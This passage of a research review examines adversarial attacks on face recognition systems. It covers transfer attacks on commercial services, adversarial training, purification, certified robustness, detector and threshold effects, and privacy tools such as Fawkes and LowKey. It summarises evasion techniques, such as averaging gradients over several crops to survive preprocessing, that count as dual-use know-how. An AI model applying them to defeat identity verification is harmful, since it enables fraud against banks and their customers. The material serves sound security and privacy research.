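Yang and colleagues also conclude that architecture matters more than the loss, and they recommend larger networks. Their figures support this for dodging. Among the seven architectures trained with CosFace's loss, the largest L-infinity median is 52% above the smallest, compared with 26% among the five losses on IResNet50. For impersonation, the gap is larger among the losses (53%) than among the architectures (42%). The comparison of losses is also noisy. Yang and colleagues give AM-Softmax and CosFace the same formula, yet the two networks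 trained with them have the lowest and highest dodging medians of their group, so training settings, thresholds or chance must explain part of the spread. Choosing the most resistant of these models would force an attacker to change pixel values by less than one extra step.

Yang and colleagues attacked the two commercial services by transfer, using open models as surrogates. They found that face models rely on different regions of the same photograph, so a change fitted to one model's region may miss another's. Their method, landmark-guided cutout, blanks out four 7 by 7 pixel squares around randomly chosen landmarks, such as the eyes or nose, before computing each gradient. This pushes the attack to use the whole face. It succeeded against Microsoft's service in 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts. Tencent's service was more resistant, but the researchers still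 considered it inadequate for security-critical use.

### An apparent exception

A more recent experiment seems to show that ArcFace's loss does protect a model. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) placed a copper loop around a Samsung phone and sent a radio signal through it while the front camera filmed pictures of 50 people on a laptop screen. The interference drew coloured vertical lines across the recordings. At thresholds set for one false match in 1,000, two large networks trained with ArcFace's loss still made no errors. VeriLook, a commercial matcher, rejected 22% of genuine comparisons, and a matcher built on DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, rejected all of them. Fitzsimmons and Czajka conclude that the best defence is a model trained with ArcFace's loss.

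GhostFaceNet, a third ArcFace-trained network, did worse on 58% of the people, and its average rejection rate rose from 6.0% to 8.4%. Fitzsimmons and Czajka attribute this to its small size (0.82 million parameters, compared with 25 million and 65 million for the two that resisted). But the seven matchers also differ in architecture and training data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the ArcFace loss. The test was also fairly easy, because each genuine comparison paired two frames from the same clip, so both showed the same displayed picture. A real system would compare a disturbed frame with a photograph taken on another day.

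More importantly, Fitzsimmons and Czajka chose the interference signal for how much it distorted the picture, without using a face recognition model. As the weighted-sum calculation showed, random noise does far less harm than a change of the same size aligned with the weights. The coloured lines have more structure than random noise, but there is no particular reason to expect them to follow a network's gradient. A network can therefore recognise faces despite conspicuous stripes and still fail when an attacker moves each pixel value by one or two steps in the direction the gradient gives. ArcFace models failed that way in RobFR, whichever of the two versions Yang and colleagues attacked.

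### What an attacker gains from knowing the design

An owner might try to protect a model by keeping its design secret. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured how much attackers gain from knowing a target's architecture or its training photographs. The researchers added a new final layer to five public networks so that each recognised the same 100 people, then attacked them through surrogates built with different amounts of this knowledge. The table gives dodging success for whole-face changes of at most 8 steps.

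| Target | Neither known | Training photographs known | Architecture known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 40% | 51% | 93% | 94% |
| FaceNet | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 87% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 87% | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 81% | 78% | 86% | 96% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing the training photographs. The difference is clear for VGGFace and even larger for patterned stickers on the face, where knowing FaceNet's architecture raised success from 1% to 92%. For whole-face noise on the ArcFace networks, this knowledge could add little, because an attacker who knew neither the architecture nor the photographs already succeeded more than 80% of the time.

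The comparison isn't quite even, because attackers who didn't know the architecture used an ensemble of four other networks, while those who knew it used one. This may be why knowing the architecture appeared to hurt the attack on the 50-layer network. The results may also be biased in the other direction. Tong and colleagues started each 100-person recogniser from the public network of the same design, so a surrogate with the right architecture probably started from the same parameters as the target. Some of the apparent benefit of knowing the architecture may come from those shared parameters.

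The ArcFace networks were harder to attack when a single pattern had to work on 20 faces at once. The attack's success rate then fell to between 3% and 8%, compared with 15% for VGGFace and 21% for FaceNet. An attacker who can compute a separate pattern for each photograph doesn't have this restriction.

Similar training also seems to help an attack transfer. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) attacked an ArcFace network inside software that replaces real faces with synthetic ones, then measured how often recognition models could still identify the person. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the average was 0.2% without an attack, 1.7% with FaceNet as the surrogate, 8.5% with CosFace, whose loss resembles ArcFace's, and 20.1% with the ArcFace network itself.

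### Training on attacked photographs

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout training and makes it learn from the altered photographs. Yang and colleagues write the goal as finding network parameters ω and class vectors W that

minimise (1/n) Σ max L(f(xᵢ + ηᵢ), yᵢ, W), where each maximum is over ‖ηᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here yᵢ is the identity of the person in photograph xᵢ, ηᵢ is the change to that photograph, and L is the training loss. For each batch, the computer first uses repeated gradient steps to find the permitted change that raises the loss most (the inner maximisation). It then holds the altered photographs fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on them. It must recompute the changes for every batch, because changes that worked against the old parameters may not work against the new ones. Yang and colleagues set ε to 8 and took nine attack steps, which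 makes training take roughly ten times as much computation.

Besides this standard version, they tested TRADES, which trains on unaltered photographs and adds a penalty when a small change to a photograph alters the output. They also combined the standard version with four losses designed for faces. The other three defences process the photograph without changing training. These are the medians for the same attacks as before.

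| Defence | Accuracy | L-infinity, dodging | L-infinity, impersonation | L2, dodging | L2, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Fewer colour levels | 99.6% | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 | 1.86 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial training | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 | 2.14 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 | 2.38 | 2.51 |
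| Adversarial training, SphereFace loss | 88.9% | 9.88 | 12.69 | 1.43 | 1.93 |
| Adversarial training, AM-Softmax loss | 85.0% | 9.88 | 10.64 | 2.00 | 2.41 |
| Adversarial training, CosFace loss | 86.2% | 9.83 | 10.02 | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| Adversarial training, ArcFace loss | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 | 1.86 | 2.35 |

Of the defences here, only adversarial training raised the L-infinity medians to around 10 steps, about six times the best ordinary model's median for dodging and seven times for impersonation. These medians exceed the 8-step limit used in training, so attacks within that limit failed on more than half the pairs. The gain is smaller under the L2 norm, which the training did not use. TRADES raised the best dodging median from 0.85 to 2.38, less than threefold.

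Accuracy drops sharply. A model that is right on 91.3% of LFW's 6,000 pairs makes about 520 errors, compared with 24 for one that is right on 99.6%. The face-specific losses, which improve accuracy in ordinary training, reduced it here.

Adversarial training also lowers the accuracy of object classifiers, but face embeddings create further difficulties. A classifier is used on the same classes it was trained on, so developers can train it against the specific errors an attacker wants to cause. A face model must also resist attacks involving people who were not in its training set. An attacker can target any point on the sphere of embeddings, but training covers only attacks among the people in the training set. Training the model to keep the embeddings of those people's altered photographs near their class vectors does not guarantee that a stranger's embedding will be equally stable.

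However, adversarial training lowers accuracy even when the model identifies people from a fixed list. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) compares ordinary and adversarially trained versions of one classifier design, using a limit of about 8 steps. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 96.9% to 93.3% on FaceScrub and from 91.2% to 83.4% on CelebA, both collections of celebrity photographs.

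Some newer methods train the embedding directly. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, use a triplet loss, which compares three photographs. The anchor a and the positive p show the same person, and the negative n shows someone else. The loss is

max(0, sim(n, a) − sim(p, a) + μ)

where sim is the similarity of two embeddings and μ is a small margin. The computer alters the anchor to make it less similar to the person's other photograph. It then searches the batch for the stranger who now looks most similar to the altered anchor, and uses that photograph as the negative. Suppose μ is 0.2. Before the attack, the anchor has a similarity of 0.6 to the same person and 0.1 to the closest stranger, so the loss is zero and the model learns nothing. If the attack changes these to 0.3 and 0.25, the loss is 0.15, and training pulls the two photographs of the person together and pushes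 the stranger away.

Shapira and colleagues designed their training mainly against changes to features such as age and lighting, and added two steps of pixel-space attack with a limit of 24. They started from models that were already trained and included a separate loss term for unaltered photographs. At a loose threshold of one false match in 100, one hardened network accepted 99.5% of genuine LFW pairs, compared with 99.1% before, a difference of one pair out of 216. It is encouraging that accuracy didn't collapse, but they did not measure how large a purely pixel-space attack these networks withstand, so their result can't be compared with RobFR's. Each training run took about four days on eight GPUs.

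Rosberg and colleagues train a copy of an ArcFace network, without labels, to give an altered photograph the same embedding that the original network gives the unaltered one. They report that this helped mainly against distortions such as artificial snow and fog, and that a filter that removes fine detail helped more against pixel noise.

Training a recogniser to resist one kind of change may not help it resist another. Tong and colleagues retrained their five recognisers on faces with adversarial rectangles, a defence designed against patterned spectacles. The retrained VGGFace was right more than 70% of the time when attacked with stickers or spectacles. But colour grids on face masks defeated four of the five retrained recognisers in more than 70% of attempts.

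### Filters, purifiers and detectors

Input transformations are easier to add because they don't change the network. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including much of the adversarial noise. In RobFR, it raised the median L-infinity perturbation needed for dodging to 2.77 steps. But Carlini and Wagner's longer search reduced the L2 median to 0.75, within the range of the undefended models, so the protection depended on the attack being weak. Attackers can counter such filters in general by including them in their own calculation. If rounding makes the gradient useless, they can compute it as though the filter did nothing, while still testing the attack on the filtered image.

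Random resizing and padding looks much better in the table. It barely reduced accuracy and was nearly as robust as standard adversarial training under the L2 norm. However, the attacks Yang and colleagues describe compute one gradient per step, for one random resizing. An attacker who averages the gradients over many resizings can find a change that works on most of them, much as Sharif and colleagues made their glasses work on many photographs of the wearer. The figure of 1.86 therefore probably overstates the defense's robustness.

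Purification tries to reconstruct the original photograph. DiffPure, the best-known version, adds random noise to drown out the adversarial pattern, then removes both with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. Shapira and colleagues tested it against attackers who didn't know it was in use. It raised a face network's acceptance rate for genuine pairs by up to 36.6 percentage points against DiffPrivate, an attack that mixes visible edits with hidden pixel noise. Against their own attack, which makes only visible edits, it lowered the rate by up to 6 points.

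Attackers who know about the purifier can adapt. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes attacks that break DiffPure by computing gradients through the entire denoising process, in segments so that the calculation fits in memory. Newer purifiers vary the amount of noise across the picture. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) reports that this beats most adversarial training and purification methods on three image collections, including under strong adaptive attack. However, its method protects image classifiers, not face embeddings.

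A system can also try to detect and reject altered photographs. Goswami and colleagues' detector was at least 99.7% accurate on one collection, but Sharif and colleagues later fooled a similar detector and the face network at the same time. Detectors can also raise false alarms. One that wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary photographs would turn away more genuine users than the best algorithm in NIST's mugshot test, which misses about 0.2% of matching pairs. As a compromise, Kilany and Mahfouz describe a system that purifies only the photographs its detector flags.

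### Certified limits

If a model resists one attack, a better attack might still succeed. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) contrasts testing a model with attacks to formally analyzing the model itself. Formal analysis can provide a certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the decision, whatever method the attacker uses.

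Randomised smoothing is one way to get a certificate. The system adds random noise to many copies of the photograph, makes a decision on each and takes the majority. A small change to the photograph can shift the vote only a little. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the decision has two outcomes, no change with an L2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can reverse it. Here p is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that give the majority answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. The formula is the two-outcome case of the one in *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet amount to security.

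The guarantee is small for a face image. If σ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 64 steps out of 255) and 99% of the noisy copies match, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58. Spread over 37,632 pixel values, that is an average change of 0.76 steps out of 255. In RobFR, changes of about this size fool ordinary models on half the pairs. To get even this guarantee, the model would have to recognise faces through heavy noise. *LipNeXt* (2026) adds that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image, and that it can occasionally certify an image that isn't safe.

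*Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies smoothing to a task similar to face verification, deciding whether a submitted picture matches one on file. It also adds a faint pattern to the stored picture, which strengthens the match and enlarges the certified radius. The pictures are not of faces, but a face system also controls its reference photographs and could add a pattern to them.

The other main approach limits how much the network can magnify a change to the image. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit of almost 800,000 for AlexNet. In a 1-Lipschitz network the limit is one, so a change to the image moves the output by no more than the size of that change. Certificates for classifiers usually compare the scores of different classes, but a face model has no such scores. *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proved that a 1-Lipschitz face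 model can still have a certificate, whose size is proportional to the length of the embedding before rescaling.

The geometry explains why length matters. Let F(x) be the embedding before rescaling. A change of size δ moves the tip of this vector by at most δ, which can turn its direction by at most the angle whose sine is δ/‖F(x)‖. If the angle to the reference embedding is g degrees from the threshold, and g is below 90, the decision is safe as long as

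δ < ‖F(x)‖ · sin g

In the earlier example, a woman's two photographs are 53 degrees apart and the threshold is 73.5, which leaves a gap of about 20 degrees, whose sine is 0.35. Certifying against every change of up to 8 steps per pixel value, which is an L2 norm of 6.1 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, would require an embedding length of at least 17.5. Ordinary face training does not encourage long embeddings, because the comparison uses only their direction. Paik and colleagues found that applying such a training method to typical face systems gives very small certified limits. They proposed another method that gives larger limits and demonstrated it on proof-of-concept networks.

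Certified networks for ordinary images have since grown much larger, and *LipNeXt* describes classifiers with a billion parameters. Earlier, *LipSim* (2023) trained a 1-Lipschitz network to imitate the embeddings of DreamSim, which measures how similar two pictures look. No known certified face model comes close to the accuracy of commercial systems, and no known later benchmark repeats RobFR's measurements on newer hardened face models.

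Researchers still test attacks on the older models. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tried artificially generated faces on RobFR's adversarially trained models and Paik and colleagues' certified one, and found that they too could be vulnerable. The certificate covers only small changes to a given photograph, and the attackers submitted a new face, so the result does not contradict it.

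## Do the attacks survive a complete recognition system?

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker gave the network a digital face image that was already cropped, aligned and resized. A complete system does this preparation itself, and it may also check that a live person is in front of the camera. Small pixel changes have to survive all of these steps before the network computes an embedding.

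### Access to the digital image

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) describes its attack setting as purely digital, meaning that the attacker can edit the image file and pass it directly to the system. This is realistic for photographs that people upload, such as a profile picture or a portrait sent to a bank to open an account remotely. It is also realistic if an attacker has tampered with a device so that it sends a stored picture instead of the camera's.

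People have much less control over other pictures of themselves. *SoK* (2021), a survey by Wenger, Shan and colleagues, gives the examples of photographs posted by friends, pictures in government databases and footage from surveillance cameras. The FBI, for instance, searches driving licence photographs.

With a live camera, the attacker has to change the scene instead of the image file. According to Wei, Yu and Zhao's *Face De-Identification* (2026), that change must then survive effects including lens distortion, sensor noise, colour correction and compression. Early adversarial patches, whose designers did not model these effects, succeeded much less often after realistic capture. Sharif and colleagues, by contrast, designed their printed spectacles with a camera in mind.

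According to *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), many systems also run two checks before they compare faces. An anti-spoofing model tries to distinguish a live face from a print or a screen, and a quality check rejects poor pictures. Someone who prints an altered photograph and holds it up to the camera has to pass both.

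Cao and colleagues also surveyed people in the industry, who considered cheap, visible attacks a greater threat than sophisticated, invisible ones. An unattended door has no guard to notice a visible attack. The survey accompanied the researchers' own cheap, visible attack, so they had an interest in this answer.

### Cropping and resizing

Even an uploaded photograph usually goes through the system's own face detector, but some pixel changes survive this step. Zhong and Deng's altered photographs reduced the accuracy of four commercial services to about 70%, although each service prepared the pictures in its own way. The test did not separate the effect of this preparation from the effect of attacking an unfamiliar network.

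Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, isolated the effect of preparation by using the same ArcFace network for the attack and the system. They took 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities from CelebA-HQ, each 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and tried to stop the network from matching them to other photographs of the same people. The three attacks were the momentum method and two privacy tools, LowKey and TIP-IM, discussed below. Each attack computed its gradient through the cropping and resizing steps, back to the full-size picture.

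The comparison covered seven face detectors, which draw the box around the face in different places, and four resizing methods. The table shows LowKey's success rate in per cent. Each row is the detector the attacker used to compute the changes, and each column is the detector in the system under attack.

| Attacker's detector | MTCNN | OpenCV | Dlib | MediaPipe | YOLO | Centerface | RetinaFace |
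|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100 | 66 | 96 | 95 | 98 | 94 | 99 |
| OpenCV | 94 | 100 | 97 | 95 | 90 | 92 | 92 |
| Dlib | 53 | 23 | 100 | 96 | 47 | 83 | 48 |
| MediaPipe | 57 | 22 | 99 | 100 | 53 | 85 | 54 |
| YOLO | 100 | 67 | 95 | 96 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Centerface | 58 | 22 | 80 | 84 | 51 | 100 | 53 |
| RetinaFace | 100 | 64 | 95 | 96 | 100 | 93 | 100 |

LowKey always succeeded when the attacker and the recognition system used the same face detector. When they used different detectors, its success rate averaged 78% across the 42 combinations. The lowest rate was 22%, when the attacker used MediaPipe or Centerface and the system used OpenCV. The effect also depended on which side used which detector. Changes computed with OpenCV worked at least 90% of the time against every other system, but attackers using any other detector had their lowest success rate against OpenCV.

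A different crop weakens an attack because the change consists of thousands of tiny adjustments, each matched to the network's gradient at one position. If the system crops the face more tightly or slightly to one side, each adjustment reaches a different position, where it may have no effect or the wrong one. Croft and colleagues measured how much the detectors' boxes overlapped and found that attacks tended to weaken more when the overlap was smaller, but the relationship was loose. For changes computed with Centerface, overlap explained only about 15% of the variation.

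The choice of resizing method made little difference, with one exception. When the attacker used area averaging, a common method, photographs altered by LowKey had an average cosine similarity of −0.48 to −0.59 with the originals, whichever method the system used. The exception was the momentum attack computed with nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps one pixel from each small block and discards the rest. This attack had almost no effect, leaving similarities of 0.87 to 0.99. On systems that used other methods, it may have failed because it altered only the pixels that nearest-neighbour resizing keeps, and those methods averaged them with their unaltered neighbours. That can't explain why the attack also failed on a system that used nearest-neighbour resizing.

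In the main tests, the system reused the face box from the original photograph, but a real system would have to find the face again in the altered one. When Croft and colleagues ran the same detector, MTCNN, on the altered photographs, the box moved slightly and overlapped the original by about 93%. That small shift raised LowKey's average similarity from −0.58 to −0.30 and the momentum attack's from −0.16 to 0. Similarities this low would still prevent a match at any ordinary threshold, but the increase shows how closely the changes were fitted to one crop.

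Attackers can reduce this weakness by computing each gradient over several crops and resizings. Croft and colleagues used nine versions of the picture at each step, five with different detectors and four with different resizings. Against OpenCV, this raised LowKey's success from 66% to 90%, the momentum attack's from 69% to 89% and TIP-IM's from 84% to 90%. (The paper's abstract gives the largest improvement as 27%, but the largest in its results table is LowKey's 24 points.) They drew the five detectors at random from the same software library as the seven in the test, so the five probably included the tested system's own detector. The improvement might be smaller against a commercial detector that the attacker has never seen.

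The size of the pixel changes in this study is unclear. Croft and colleagues list limits of 8 steps out of 255 for LowKey and the momentum attack and 12 for TIP-IM. But they also report that the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how closely a picture resembles its original, averaged about 12.5 decibels. By the usual formula, this corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 60 steps, whereas a limit of 12 would guarantee at least 26 decibels. They expect that success would have fallen much further if the attacks had been given a noise budget, which suggests that the stated limits may not have applied. If the changes were that large, a different crop might do more damage to the faint changes that most pixel-space research concerns than it did here.

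The study also leaves out alignment, because CelebA-HQ photographs are already aligned. It didn't test impersonation either. A different crop would probably weaken impersonation more, since the attack has to bring the embedding close to one particular person's.

### The effect of the threshold

The size of the largest drop in Croft and colleagues' study also depends on their thresholds. They set a separate threshold for each combination of detector and resizing method, so that 5% of comparisons between different people would be false matches. When the attacker used Centerface, the average similarity between a person's unaltered photograph and their other photographs, altered by LowKey, was 0.36 on the OpenCV system and 0.41 on the Dlib system. The attack succeeded 80% of the time on Dlib and 22% on OpenCV, even though the embeddings were closer together on Dlib. This is probably because Dlib's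 crops give different people more similar embeddings, so that system needed a higher threshold.

A false match rate of 5% is far higher than a secure system would allow. A stricter threshold makes dodging easier, so all these attacks would probably have succeeded more often at the threshold a bank would use.

Loose thresholds exaggerate the danger of impersonation. RobFR set its thresholds to maximise accuracy on LFW, and many other studies allow one false match in 1,000. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking High Confidence* that NIST reports results at one false match in a million, and that researchers have rarely studied impersonation at such strict settings.

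An attacker who has the network's parameters can often meet a stricter threshold by moving the embedding further, though this requires a larger pixel change. With a transferred photograph, the attacker has to accept whatever similarity it reaches on the target network. If a transferred photograph reaches a cosine similarity of 0.35 with the person to be impersonated, it passes at ArcFace's threshold in RobFR, 0.284, but the same photograph on the same network fails at the 0.45 that Song and colleagues used.

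A stricter threshold lowers the success rate more when more photographs pass only narrowly. Zhong and Deng's attack on Face++ is the best evidence that transferred pixel changes can survive a fairly strict threshold. Its success rate fell by less than 15 percentage points when the threshold was made a hundred times stricter. But their strictest threshold had a false match rate of one in 100,000, which is ten times looser than one in a million.

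In August 2026, Kim and colleagues reported 92.8% success at impersonating people on Amazon Rekognition with a confidence threshold of 99, the level Amazon recommends for law enforcement. They reconstructed a face rather than making a bounded pixel change.

### Altering photographs before posting them

The same methods can protect privacy. Companies such as Clearview AI have collected billions of photographs from the web to build face-search databases. Several research groups have released tools for altering photographs before posting them, so that these searches fail.

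Fawkes and LowKey are meant to alter photographs that end up in the database, while the photograph later used to search it, perhaps from a street camera, is unaltered. TIP-IM instead alters a new photograph of a person so that a search with it will not find the ordinary photographs of them in the database.

Fawkes, which Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, developed at the University of Chicago, moves the embedding of each photograph towards that of someone very different. If xᵗ is a photograph of this other person, the tool looks for the x′ that will

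minimise ‖f(x′) − f(xᵗ)‖ subject to DSSIM(x′, x) < 0.007

This is the impersonation problem with the norm limit replaced by a limit on DSSIM, the structural dissimilarity index, which measures visible distortion. A company that collects a woman's altered photographs will associate her name with the wrong region of the embedding space. The embedding of an unaltered photograph of her falls where her real face belongs, so the system chooses someone else whose embedding is nearby.

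Shan and colleagues reported complete protection when Fawkes and the company used the same network. Protection was weaker when the networks differed, but it recovered to at least 95% when Fawkes computed its changes on an adversarially trained network. The team also tested three commercial services with 82 photographs of one member. They altered and uploaded 50 and searched with the other 32. Changes computed on an ordinary network prevented every match on Microsoft's service, 34% of matches on Amazon's and none on Face++. Changes computed on the adversarially trained network prevented every match on all three. A test with one person is weak evidence of how well the tool would work for others.

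LowKey is designed to survive a complete system. Cherepanova and colleagues used four networks as surrogates and included the system's preparation in the calculation. For embeddings of length one, their tool looks for the x′ that will

maximise (1/2n) Σ (‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖²) − α · LPIPS(x, x′)

The sum runs over the n surrogate networks fᵢ. A detects, aligns and resizes the face, and G applies a slight blur, which makes the change less dependent on fine detail. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look by comparing their features in another network, and α sets how heavily the tool penalises that difference. The tool puts no norm bound on the change.

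They uploaded photographs of 530 celebrities, including altered photographs of 100 of them. They then searched with unaltered photographs of those 100. The Amazon database also held a million pictures of other people. The table shows how often each service returned the right person as its first result or among its first 50.

| Photographs in the database | Amazon, first result | Amazon, first 50 | Microsoft, first result |
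|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Altered with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Altered with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The column for the first 50 results matters because police may examine a whole list of candidates. By this measure, Fawkes gave almost no protection on Amazon. Cherepanova and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but they used the published Fawkes code at its strongest setting. A later study by another group also found that the original version of Fawkes rarely worked.

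LowKey did less well on full-size photographs. In a smaller test with 10 people, Amazon still found the right person among its first 50 results 32.5% of the time. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute this to the services' detection, alignment and resizing, which affect large pictures more. Saving the altered photographs as JPEG files weakened the protection only slightly, raising Amazon's rate in the main test from 2.4% to 3.8%.

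The researchers also describe the changes made by both tools as noticeable. LowKey alters skin texture and adds spots. When they raised the penalty α from 0.05 to 0.08 to make the changes less obvious, Amazon's rate for the first 50 results rose to 17.2%. They suspect that nobody can fool the best systems without visible changes.

TIP-IM, introduced by Yang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks*, is closer to a standard pixel-space attack. It changes each pixel value by at most 12 steps and minimises

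‖f(x′) − f(xᵗ)‖² − ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

so the embedding moves towards a target and away from the original. The tool has ten permitted targets. At each step it tries all of them and follows the one that makes the most progress. An optional further term penalises unnatural-looking pictures.

In a white-box test on LFW, TIP-IM made the first search result someone other than the person in the photograph more than 95% of the time. On networks that TIP-IM had not used, the average was about 80%, or about 68% if the person must also be absent from the first five results. *Face Encryption via Frequency-Restricted Identity-Agnostic Attacks* (2023), which proposes a rival method, criticises TIP-IM for succeeding only 70.4% of the time when it used ArcFace to attack a ResNet50 network, and adds that the true identity mostly remained in the top five. In Yang, Dong and colleagues' own results for that pair,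 the true identity stayed in the top five about 43% of the time.

They also searched a Tencent service with 20 altered faces. A permitted target came first in 6 searches and was in the top five in 16. These counts don't show how often the real person disappeared from the results. All LFW tests used faces already cropped to 112 by 112 pixels, so they did not measure the effect of a different detector.

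### Protection that cannot be updated

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that altering photographs before they enter a database can't protect people in the long run. Once a company has copied an altered photograph, nobody can improve the alteration, but the company can try any number of networks on it, including ones that do not exist yet. A person's face changes slowly, so a network that overcomes the alteration ten years later may still identify them.

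They first tested the tools against a company that knows about them. Anyone could use Fawkes and LowKey, so the company could run them on public photographs of other people and train its network to give the altered and unaltered versions similar embeddings. Before this training, the network failed to recognise 55% to 77% of the pictures of protected people, compared with 8% for everyone else. After it, protected people were no harder to recognise than others. This is easier than ordinary adversarial training, because the altered photographs cannot be updated to fool the new network. The researchers also trained a detector that identified altered photographs with 99.8% precision and recall, so a company could discard them.

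They then tested the case of a company that only adopts newer networks. The original Fawkes substantially increased errors only on the network it was designed for. An updated version, released in April 2021, worked on several older networks but failed on MagFace, a face model from the month before, and on a version of OpenAI's general image model CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. LowKey worked on MagFace but failed on the adapted CLIP.

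These results show that the changes failed to transfer to some unfamiliar networks, but they are weaker evidence than they seem that the changes become less effective over time. MagFace was already public when the updated Fawkes appeared, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. In a separate, more direct test with object classifiers, changes computed on networks available in 2015 worked well on other networks of that period but hardly at all on much later ones.

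Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that someone could design a new tool that fools CLIP, but it would not protect photographs that a company had already copied. When half of a person's photographs had the original Fawkes changes and half had the updated ones, the network that the update was designed to fool had an error rate of only 6%. A single unaltered photograph online also greatly weakened the protection, and most people already have at least one. A company could also restrict its database to photographs posted before these tools existed.

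Their tests used pre-aligned celebrity photographs, with one protected person at a time. Alignment favoured the protective tools, because their changes to the photographs did not have to survive unfamiliar preprocessing. But a curated collection may make recognition easier than with photographs from the web.

The Fawkes team had expected some of this. According to UChicago News' *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*, Ben Zhao, one of the tool's developers, predicted "short-term countermeasures" when the team introduced it, but a lasting role for image-altering tools. In *SoK*, written after the objection, he and three other team members conceded most of it, writing that no existing tool gives strong protection against systems that keep improving, and that one clean photograph is enough for a modern system to identify someone. They suggested looking for methods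 with provable guarantees, or having social media platforms protect all their users' photographs and block mass copying. Neither would recover photographs that companies already hold, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation instead.

An attacker who alters a photograph to fool a system at the moment of use, such as during a remote login, has the advantage of acting second. The operator has to choose a network first, so the attacker can adapt to it, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. TIP-IM also alters the search photograph, but its users lose this advantage when they post the photograph online, because anyone with a copy can search with it again using a better network.

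## What does a limit on pixel change measure, and what does it miss?

In most experiments on adversarial changes, a computer checks that the change is within a norm bound, and nobody looks at the altered pictures. Researchers still describe the changes as imperceptible, as *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) does. The bound stands in for two human judgements: that people would not notice the change, and that the photograph still shows the same person. These judgements can differ, since everyone would notice a bright red dot on a woman's forehead without mistaking her for someone else.

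### The case for a bound

A limit on pixel change lets researchers test a model on thousands of attacked photographs without having people judge each one. If everyone agrees that a photograph shows a particular woman, and an attacker moves each pixel value by only a few steps out of 255, the photograph should still show her, because such a small change can't turn one face into another. Any new answer from the model is therefore an error. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this reuse of the original label "label propagation", because the correct label of one picture spreads to all the pictures close to it.

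A bound also makes claims testable. A single picture can disprove a developer's claim that a model resists every change of up to 8 steps, but a developer who claims only that it resists subtle changes can dismiss any successful attack as not subtle enough. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider such falsifiability essential. They also point out that random testing rarely finds rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attacker who searches within the bound may find it directly.

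Mathematical proofs need a precisely defined set of changes too. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove what a certificate guarantees about a model's accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of photographs and has a certificate at a given ε for each of those photographs. No attack within ε can then push its accuracy below 80%. The proof assumes that the correct answer never changes within ε of a photograph. Photographs with different correct answers must therefore be at least 2ε apart, since a picture halfway between two closer ones would need two correct answers. With an L-infinity bound of 8, photographs of two different people would have to differ by at least 16 steps in at least one of their 37,632 values, and a slight difference in pose or hairline is enough to do that.

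Whether a limit on pixel change prevents a change in an image's true class depends partly on the norm. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared handwritten digits on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One 7 and one 9 were only 3.21 apart in the L2 norm, although they differed by 0.996 in at least one pixel. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 gives a larger L2 distance, 8.4, but leaves the digit readable. An L2 limit that permitted this noise would therefore also let an attacker turn the 7 into the 9. An L-infinity limit of 0.3 permits the noise but prevents that change, which is one reason researchers often prefer that norm.

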